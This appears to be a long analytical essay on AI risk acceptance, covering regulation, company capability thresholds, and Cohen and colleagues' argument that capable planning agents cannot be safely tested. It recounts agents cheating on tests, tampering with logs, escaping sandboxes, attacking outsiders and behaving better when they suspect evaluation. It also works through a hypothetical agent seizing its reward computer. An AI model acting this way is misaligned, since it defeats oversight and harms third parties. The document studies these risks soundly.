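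The executive has a separate limit for disasters. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at once as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. On its face, the same limit applies whether the accident kills 50 people or 50 million, but the executive had chemical plants in mind, not AI systems that nobody can stop.

### Residual risk in the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act makes the cycle a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, act on them, and repeat this for as long as the system is in use. It must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and give users the information and training they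 need. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable".

Article 9 sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk and leaves the provider to judge first whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined in advance, so an authority could at least check whether the company later changed them. The duty to reduce risk through design as far as "technically feasible" also does not mention cost, so on paper it is stricter than the British test.

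These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. In December 2026, the provider of a recruitment agent has no duties under Article 9. The provider of our payment agent will probably never have any, because paying suppliers is not on the list.

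Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose systemic risks, have had to assess and reduce those risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them. Most of the large developers rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter has to define tiers of risk in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and explain which tiers it accepts and why. It also has to leave a safety margin for errors in its estimates. If the risk is unacceptable or soon will be, the company must act, which may mean restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it.

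This is a real acceptance criterion, and it allows for refusal, but the company writes it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is meant to satisfy both the code and a Californian law on frontier AI. Its process covers models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses only internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. That qualification matters because the break-in at Hugging Face last summer was carried out mainly by a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

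### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, which Raji and Bashir date to the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, is for organisations that deploy agents. Under it, organisations should assess and limit the risks beforehand, keep named people accountable, use technical controls and make sure users know their responsibilities. In practice, an organisation would choose a suitable task, restrict the agent's tools and data, and decide which steps need human approval. Each organisation decides how much residual risk to accept.

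In Khoo and colleagues' Agentic Risk and Capability framework, an organisation scores each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and sets a minimum score for both. Risks that reach the minimum need safeguards, which come in levels, from fundamental requirements down to good practice for high-risk systems.

They work through two imaginary agents. The first searches the web and writes research reports, and 38 risks on their draft list apply to it. Its owner sets the minimum at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves ten risks and their 17 safeguards. The second agent writes and deploys simple web apps for people who cannot program. It starts with 48 risks, and its more cautious owner sets both minimums at 3, which leaves 25. So moving a minimum by one point on the five-point scale can considerably change how many risks an organisation has to treat.

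With the first owner's minimums, this filter drops from the list a risk that scores 3 for likelihood and 5 for impact, the score for a catastrophe. The owner would then never consider a safeguard against it or estimate the risk that remained afterwards. This may not matter much for an agent that writes research reports, but an organisation with a more dangerous agent would need an extra rule that keeps every catastrophic risk on the list, however unlikely.

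Khoo and colleagues expect "significant residual risk" to remain even after an organisation has applied several controls, because a filter trained on past attacks may miss a new kind, and because two abilities that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. An organisation that thinks the residual risk is too high has to do more, but the framework provides no scale for making that judgement, as it does for the first sorting.

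The wider set of practices is also unevenly developed. Companies have restricted permissions and kept logs for decades, and much of that carries over to agents. But testing large groups of interacting agents is still a research problem, as is deciding who is responsible for an agent when one company trained the model, another wrote the software around it and a third runs the computers. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what AI security most needed. Among the things to be developed, a risk management framework for agentic AI ranked tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell this kind of oversight, though outside reviewers checked the paper with that in mind. The ranking suggests that people in the field consider the existing frameworks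 incomplete.

### Company promises tied to capability thresholds

Frontier developers began writing their own acceptance criteria in 2023. They mostly chose capability thresholds instead of probabilities of harm, because testing whether a model can do something dangerous is much easier than estimating how often it will do so. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer promises to have certain safeguards in place before going further.

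The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds. When a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI will not deploy it until it has "sufficiently" minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the same condition applies during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

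Promises like these, which Senator Sanders' office has called a self-imposed moratorium, are closer to a conditional one, since a company may continue past the threshold if it considers its safeguards good enough. The promises don't define "sufficiently" numerically either.

The promises got their first serious test on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, disclosed that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models themselves. The company has a commercial interest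 in looking careful, but delays and extra computing on that scale are expensive, so the framework was clearly having some effect.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI went ahead with the release under stronger safeguards, whereas a prohibition based on the same threshold would have ended the project.

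OpenAI is also rewriting the framework. Most of it dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic argued at the time that its own safeguards prevented misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. It had promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, but loosened that commitment in February 2026. Updating a policy as evidence comes in is sensible, and the risk management cycle requires it. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is responding to evidence or weakening its commitments, especially when it makes the change just as its models approach the old limit.

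### OpenAI's safeguards and the September pause

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is the company's fullest account so far of how it handles residual risk. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed summary in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model passes through three stages: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release. It needs a safety review before each new stage, and if the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

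OpenAI relies on four layers of protection. It trains the model to behave as intended, limits what the model can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors the model so that people can step in. How much it relies on each layer changes from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm, so it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI describes a major change in risk once employees use the model for real work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so isolation offers much less protection.

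In the payment example, the value of the four layers depends on how often one cause defeats several of them. OpenAI seems to have learned this from the Hugging Face incident. The company wrote in August that it had redesigned its network controls so that one compromised task or service would not by itself open a route to the internet. Its monitoring may still have a weakness, because part of it relies on reading the model's written reasoning. Research by Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning does not always reflect what a model is doing (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). A model that had learned both to misbehave and to write innocent-looking reasoning would weaken two layers at once. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to make this less likely.

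The new arrangements soon failed in part. On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise sent questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But the work continued for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Under the company's August rules, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds in its headline that the "kill switch failed". OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, looked for the cause and added two barriers that work independently of each other.

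This episode can be read either way. Layered protection worked as intended in that isolation failed, but monitoring caught the failure quickly, no serious harm followed, and the company stopped its most valuable work for eleven days to fix the problem. But the layer that OpenAI relied on most during research had failed again, two months after a much worse incident, and so had the means of stopping the work.

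OpenAI has since built a better switch. *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself breaks down, as it should with a safety device. But the 35 seconds don't include the time staff take to decide. In September, a person was looking at the alert within about 18 minutes, and most of the delay came after that. A faster switch helps if the old one caused that delay, but much less if staff were unsure whether to use it.

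OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators in aviation and nuclear power already write them. Like a licence application, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI describes rigorous safety cases as an aspiration, partly because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. For now, OpenAI trains its models under the early guidelines.

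### Estimating a catastrophe that has never happened

A bad estimate for the payment agent is corrected within a year. Critics of risk management point out that this does not work for a catastrophe, because there may be no later chance to use the corrected estimate.

If an agent completes n tasks without a catastrophe, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. A clean first year of 200,000 tasks therefore rules out only rates above 3 in 200,000, which is three catastrophes a year at that volume. To show from experience alone that the frequency is below 1 in 5,000 a year, the British limit for an accident that kills 50 people, the company would need about 15,000 clean years. A thousand companies running the same agent could collect that evidence in 15 years, but only if the agent never changed, and developers replace their models every few months.

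Engineers reply that they routinely estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened. For nuclear reactors, analysts worked out which combinations of broken pumps, valves and power supplies could lead to a meltdown, then multiplied the failure rates of the parts, which they could measure. AI developers can measure some of the equivalent rates, such as how often a permission limit fails or how many bad actions a reviewer misses. They cannot yet estimate how often a model will find a new way around its restrictions. The calculation must also include c, the chance that a common cause makes the safeguards fail together, which may account for nearly all of the probability of a catastrophe and which nobody can measure.

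Near misses offer better evidence because they happen more often than disasters, and a regulator who sees them becoming more frequent or more serious can act without a precise probability. The incidents of July and September showed how often isolation fails under real conditions and how long people take to respond. They provide much less evidence about a more capable model that might behave well until it could do serious damage.

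Capability thresholds are a third way to manage risk without the missing number. If a model cannot carry out a cyberattack on a well-defended system, nobody needs to know how often it would try. This is probably the best reason for using thresholds, although it assumes that tests can reveal what a model can do, which some critics deny. It also applies only to models below the threshold. Astra has now crossed it, so the case for releasing that model depends on its safeguards, and therefore on the same estimates that thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

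### Who sets the limit

The other main objection is that developers choose their own thresholds, test their own models and decide whether the models pass, while profiting if they do. An industrial operator also writes its own safety case, but a regulator publishes the limits, reads the case and, for a nuclear plant, can refuse the licence. At OpenAI, the company's leadership and board make the final decision.

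Developers can fairly reply that when they wrote the first frameworks, hardly anyone outside the laboratories knew enough about frontier models to set a sensible limit. A government that had set one in 2023 might well have chosen the wrong dangers. Publishing a threshold also lets outsiders hold a company to it. Without its framework, OpenAI would not have had to tell anyone that Astra had reached a level the company itself had labelled Critical.

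This is a better reason to let companies propose thresholds than to let them judge their own compliance. OpenAI no longer defends a purely voluntary system. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes that no company can manage this alone and asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. Outside evaluators working inside the laboratories and the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 have already weakened the companies' monopoly on judging themselves.

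A legal requirement would not by itself remove the conflict of interest. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are mandatory, but a company that follows the code still writes its own tiers of acceptable risk, which the Commission can challenge. An American law that made companies keep their promises would prevent them from quietly backing out, but it would also reward companies that had promised little. To remove the conflict, Congress would have to let someone outside the company set the minimum standard and refuse permission to continue, which would make risk management much like licensing.

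## The argument that capable agents cannot be tested for safety

Risk management depends on test results. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that such results would be nearly useless for a class of AI system they called "long-term planning agents". They concluded that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable ones. The five researchers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known in the field.

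A few months later, the lead author, Michael Cohen, defined a long-term planning agent on the Center for AI Policy Podcast as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer plans that it expects to better serve a given goal over a long period. His main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as it can over a long time.

### The premises

The argument has three premises and two conclusions.

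1. A sufficiently capable long-term planner gains by securing its reward, or whatever else its goal is, against human interference.
2. Such a planner can behave well whenever someone tests it.
3. A test realistic enough to reveal the danger has to give the system a real chance to escape control, so the test is itself dangerous.
4. Therefore no test can show that such a system is safe enough to license.
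5. Governments should therefore forbid developers to build these systems, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

Cohen's ban would be conditional. He told the podcast that some long-term planners would be harmless or even "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build one that would choose not to escape human control if it could. He would have the law allow a system once researchers can verify that it would make that choice.

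### Why an agent might seize its own reward

Suppose a firm trains an agent to run a warehouse. Every evening a manager scores the day 1 if it was good and 0 if it was bad, and training has produced an agent that picks the plan it expects to earn the most points in total. Honest work earns a point on nine days out of ten, or 900 points over 1,000 days.

The agent could instead spend five days taking over the computer that records the scores and locking the manager out. If that works, it collects a point on each of the remaining 995 days. If it fails, the manager shuts it down and it gets nothing. If the takeover succeeds with probability p, it is worth 995p points on average, which is more than 900 when p is above about 90%.

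The agent has a reason to attempt a takeover only if the horizon is long. Over 20 days, honest work earns 18 points and even a takeover that is certain to succeed earns only 15. Withholding reward more often strengthens the incentive. If a stricter manager gives a point only every other day, honest work earns 500 points, and attempting a takeover earns more on average once p is above about 50%. Cohen and colleagues stress that an advanced system trained to maximise its reward, and sometimes denied it, has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if it gets the opportunity.

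After the takeover, the agent still has an incentive to protect its reward, because the manager might cut the power. Anything that makes this less likely raises the agent's expected score, and the probability never falls to zero, so the agent always has a reason to do more. Cohen extends this reasoning from a warehouse computer to human extinction, which he argues would be a side effect of an agent making its reward ever more secure.

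Cohen developed a more careful version in an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. It assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and gathers information when doing so is worthwhile. The agent must also be unable to rule out in advance that interfering with its reward signal would count as success, it must be able to experiment with the signal without giving up much, and a takeover must be possible. Cohen says the paper makes no claim about whether developers are likely to build such an agent.

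Suppose the agent assigns probability q to the warehouse being a simulation built to test it, where any takeover fails and ends in a shutdown. The takeover is then worth (1 − q) × 995p. If p is 95%, the takeover beats honest work only when q is below about 5%, so an agent with even a modest suspicion that it is in a test will do honest work. But the same suspicion would restrain it in the real warehouse. The agent is dangerous only if it can tell the two apart, or at least be fairly sure when it is not in a test, so Premise 2 requires more than an agent that often suspects a test.

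### Goals, capability and self-preservation

The warehouse agent pursues reward, but the argument also applies to agents with other goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how an unintended goal, a drive for self-preservation and enough capability would combine.

They see two ways for a goal to go wrong. A developer may specify it badly, so that the system follows the instruction literally but defeats its purpose. Or the system may learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout training and testing but departs from it afterwards. If the firm wanted the warehouse agent to keep customers supplied, but the agent had learned to keep the shelves full, nobody would notice until a product stopped selling. Tests can miss this kind of fault even if the system never deceives anyone, so the case against relying on them does not depend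 entirely on deception.

Self-preservation follows from almost any goal, because a system cannot achieve its goal once someone switches it off. Bengio and colleagues add that a model could learn self-preservation by imitating people, or someone could build it in on purpose.

How a self-preserving system responds to this depends on how strong it is. While people can still shut it down, its best plan may be to cooperate, or to fake good behaviour until it no longer has to. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a well-planned coup, and think a bargain between people and such a system would last only while neither side could be sure of winning. The chance of losing control and the damage that would follow should therefore rise with capability, and with the compute that developers use for agents.

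A system's range of action matters too. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who is completely paralysed and cannot act on the world, however intelligent. But they warn against taking too much comfort from a system being confined to the internet, since the head of an organisation can now do the whole job remotely.

They don't estimate how likely any of this is. They argue that the precautionary principle applies because nobody has shown these scenarios to be impossible and the harm could be irreversible. That standard is easy to meet, and a sceptic can fairly ask for evidence that any of this has begun to happen in real systems.

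### Whether today's agents fit the description

The most obvious objection to premise 1 is that today's agents are language models, which learned most of what they can do by predicting human text. Cohen largely agreed in 2024. He called the chatbots of the time reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", and said their strength came from imitation. He also thinks a pure imitator of people would be safe however good it became, because its plans would be about as effective as a person's. He would therefore exempt such systems from the ban. Bengio and colleagues worry more about imitation, since people lie and try to stay alive, and a model that runs as thousands of fast copies could do both on a much larger scale.

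A second weakness is that training a system with rewards doesn't necessarily produce one that pursues reward. People learn from pleasure and pain, yet many would refuse a machine that gave them pleasant experiences for the rest of their lives. Cohen accepts this and says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain it. He expects capable reinforcement learners to differ, because an agent that does not rule out possible sources of reward will collect more of it. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about future training methods.

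Since then, developers have relied on long runs of reinforcement learning for their best models, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how some of those models behave under pressure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying what its agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July.

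The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, writes that they found a general way to cheat on it within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each in its own closed environment, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, though earlier accounts had blamed one or two.

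Supporters of the argument can point out that the agents put their effort into the score itself, much as the warehouse agent does. Ordinary commercial training produced agents that behaved similarly to one designed to maximise reward above all else. Amodei, whose company sells such models, thinks the same degree of misalignment in more capable agents could have been catastrophic, which is also Bengio and colleagues' point about capability. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like this one could take over the internet.

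But the incident fits the rest of the argument less well. The agents pursued a test score over a few days, a much shorter horizon than the argument assumes. Amodei describes them as sacrificing themselves for the group's success, which is nearly the opposite of self-preservation, at least for each individual agent. They also misbehaved during a test, although premise 2 implies that agents behave best when tested. That test, of hacking skill, exposed a serious problem that OpenAI could then study. Amodei himself calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how training goes wrong.

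### Whether models recognise tests

Premise 2 was mostly theoretical in 2024. Cohen expected that tests that trick an agent would work for years, perhaps supported by hundreds of papers, and then fail as soon as an agent could see through the trick. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, now has evidence that this is starting. It gave a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

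If a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, passing would be almost no evidence that it was safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models that don't recognise it. If dangerous models never recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%. If they recognise it 96% of the time, and always behave well when they do, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.7%.

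Repeating the tests probably adds little evidence, because the same few organisations write most of them, and a model that has learned to spot their style would probably spot it every time. If failures to recognise a test were independent, a dangerous model would have only about a 2.6% chance of passing 100 such tests, and a clean record would be strong evidence of safety.

The 96% figure doesn't establish that things are this bad. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that raises the same question in ordinary work has not told tests apart from real use. The figure needs to be compared with how often the model has the same suspicion when nobody is testing it. UK AISI has at least been working on that problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used models as research assistants in a simulated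 AI laboratory and examined how well they could distinguish the simulation from deployment and whether they sabotaged safety research.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that bears more directly on whether recognition changes behaviour. peralice gave models a task built to tempt them into cheating, with and without an extra line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, from 34% to 7%. The rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But the newer model behaved much better when it had reason to think that someone was measuring its behaviour, as premise 2 predicts.

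This makes Anthropic's results harder to interpret. The company tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. People who favour managing the risk can infer that developers can find a fault, train against it and reduce it by more than 90% within months. Those who favour a ban can answer that the model may have learned to behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

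A rough calculation suggests that both are partly right. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often without the warning as with it. If suspicion had reduced the sandbox figure by the same factor, the true rate would be about 15%, much worse than 3.1% but far below 39%. Nobody knows whether that factor applies to a very different task, and the effect of suspicion could be anywhere from zero to large enough to wipe out the improvement. UK AISI and Anthropic have disagreed about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

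Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI hacking test in July, Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

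A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use, and the tester can't assume either. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That is sensible, but good test results are still only a weak reason for confidence.

### Testing one step at a time

A developer might accept all this about a system that could take over the world and still think that testing will work, because no such system will appear suddenly. Models improve from one release to the next, and evaluators can measure each one. On this view, if each step is small and the last one was safe, the next one probably is too. METR (2026), for example, found Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate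 AI research and development. METR was not paid for the work, though Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

But in the warehouse example, a small rise in capability completely changes the agent's best plan. An agent with an 85% chance of a successful takeover does honest work for all 1,000 days, while its successor, whose chance is 95%, takes over in the first week. The manager could not have predicted this from the first agent's perfect record. Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to rise steadily, with no single moment at which AI becomes superhuman, but by their account that would not make behaviour change smoothly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limits of the company's safety argument.

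The better version of the objection falls back on capability thresholds, which depend on whether an agent could take over, not whether it would. They work only if the agent doesn't hide what it can do and someone has decided which results would require stopping. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's safety documents by a writer who follows them closely, complains that threshold decisions are still "a function of vibes". The company gathers a lot of data, sees the numbers go up a little, and then judges whether they have gone up enough. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low, but doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in biological capabilities in advance.

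Cohen also needs a capability threshold, because his proposed ban covers only planners able to escape control. Both sides want someone to measure capability and want developers to stop at a threshold, but they disagree about whether a developer with good safeguards and a clean record may cross it.

Another step-by-step approach is to have each generation of models supervise the next. Cohen considers this hopeless for reinforcement learners, because an agent that has taken over the scoring computer could give both itself and its supervisor the maximum reward, which is more than the manager would ever offer the supervisor.

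### Looking inside the model

If a model's behaviour can mislead testers, they can also look at what it computes. Researchers can already translate some of a model's internal activity into readable descriptions, and Anthropic uses such tools to look for test awareness that the model doesn't put into words. An investigator with these tools examines the records of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scores each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of records, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

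This is the best available answer to premise 2, since a dangerous model would have to disguise its internal activity as well as its actions. It also confirms that the problem is real. But as cheema points out, Anthropic has published hardly anything on how, or how much, awareness of being tested changed those choices. A model that notices a test and becomes more careful is more worrying than one that notices and behaves the same, and the 43% could include both.

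Checking the tool is a deeper difficulty. Researchers can train a model to have a known flaw and see whether the tool finds it, but a flaw that arises by itself in a more capable model may look different. Anthropic's risk report handles this uncertainty by giving four separate arguments for its main claim, that severe, general and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Each argument alone supports a weaker conclusion. The company's experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each support a rating of "unlikely", while its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial and its review of how it trained the current models each support only "somewhat unlikely".

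Four moderately strong arguments can add up to a very strong one, but only if they don't fail together, as with the two safeguards on the payment agent. These four might fail together, because models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which the company lists as another limitation. If they do, its alignment tests are weaker evidence than they look, and so is its good experience with earlier models, which it assessed in much the same way.

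Better inspection would not refute Cohen's proposal. The ban he describes lasts until someone can verify that a planner is safe, and a reliable way of reading a model's goals might provide that verification. The disagreement is about what developers may do until then.

### Tests that reach outsiders

Premise 3 has the clearest support from recent events. In its July test, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access, because a real attacker would have it, and ran the model without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get a software maintainer to accept malicious code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*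 (2026) concludes that no real harm resulted.

Anthropic has had similar trouble with tests it believed were sealed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 records and later discovered that it had missed a fourth, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The testers themselves were wrong about the test environment, so the incidents did not depend on the models seeing through a deception.

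Still, these accidents do not establish premise 3 in the form Cohen and colleagues need. They worry about a test that the system wins, after which nobody can repeat it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its work by 1 October. This ordinary risk management worked because the models were not capable enough to do lasting damage. But the internet access that made the test dangerous was there to make it realistic, and a more obviously artificial test is probably easier for a model to recognise. Making tests safer to address premise 3 can therefore worsen the problem in premise 2.

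Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to the recent incidents, from which Anthropic learned something that its planned tests had not shown.

### The October 2026 review of the evidence

It is easy to read too much into individual incidents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) gives a more systematic assessment of 19 studies, which cover eight properties that an AI system might need to escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three authors independently rated whether each study measured what it was meant to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold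 outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, a rating of the quality of the evidence and not the probability of the event. Six of the eight properties got the same rating. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, though the authors could not rule out that models were matching patterns in artificial prompts. The only evidence on self-copying was two studies with opposite results. No study scored high on whether its results would hold in real use.

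Three of the six authors, including the lead author, list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so readers might have expected a more alarming verdict. They also note that they chose studies partly for their influence, which would favour striking results. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that nobody had convincingly shown any of the dangerous properties by mid-2025.

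The review covers only systems available up to that date. It rated situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise a test, as "weakly implausible", the only property the evidence leaned against. UK AISI's 96% result and the sharp change in Fable 5.2's cheating came from models more than a year newer, so the review is probably out of date on this property. It also doesn't cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face about a year after its cut-off.

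Uuk and colleagues directly support premise 3 when they write that responsible researchers may never get evidence about the most dangerous properties that clearly applies to the real world, because a convincing test of whether a system would escape would have to let it try. Weak evidence would then reflect a limit on research, and a regulator who waited for strong evidence could act too late. But the same limit makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the danger. Uuk and colleagues recommend something much milder than a ban. They want regulators to invest in better tests, incident reporting and independent evaluators, without diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence.

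### From untestable to forbidden

If the three premises hold for some future agent, a clean test cannot show that the agent is safe, though it may still be safe. Conclusion 5 also requires the judgements that developers should bear the burden of proof, as they would under licensing, and that only a test could meet that burden.

An engineer might try to answer the argument by lowering p, the chance that a takeover succeeds, instead of changing the agent. If the warehouse agent has no connection to the computer that records its scores, and two people have to approve any change to that computer, a takeover may have a 5% chance of success, and honest work remains the better plan whatever the agent's goals are. This is a good reply for agents somewhat below the threshold, but it gets weaker as agents become better at finding ways around restrictions. In Cohen's framing, the banned class begins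 where nobody can be confident that p is low.

Finding that point in practice is the weakest part of the proposal. Cohen suggests listing dangerous capabilities and estimating how much compute and what kind of training would produce them. On the podcast he put the compute level below which training is safe at 10 to the "20 something", then "maybe 10 to the 30 something". That range can easily span a factor of a billion, and the threshold of 10²⁵ in the Sanders and Casar bill falls inside it. He accepts that any line drawn now would also stop some harmless systems, because nobody can yet tell which planners would take an opportunity to escape. More research could narrow the ban, but Cohen does not think governments can safely wait for it.

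## The argument that governance and liability cannot reach autonomous agents

Cohen's ban would cover planners that might escape human control. A more ordinary worry concerns agents that companies already sell. The law usually controls risky work by holding someone responsible for it, and courts and regulators often identify that person by asking who could have foreseen and prevented the harm. If several firms helped make an agent and it does something nobody foresaw, there may be no such person. One could then argue that governments should ban these agents, however modest their abilities, at least until the law can deal with them.

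*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap in detail. Reed and colleagues wrote it at Queen Mary University of London, with funding from Microsoft, after studying British rules on online platforms and financial services, data protection law and the EU AI Act.

1. An agent chooses its own means to a goal, so its user often cannot foresee what it will do.
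2. People struggle to control actions that they did not foresee.
3. The firms that build, adapt and use an agent know different things about it and control different parts of it, so none of them can fairly answer for the whole.
4. An agent's account of its own reasons is unreliable, so people cannot easily correct it, and compliance may become a performance.

An argument for a ban needs a fifth premise, that governments should forbid whatever they cannot govern in the usual way. Reed and colleagues do not add that premise.

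### One contract and three firms

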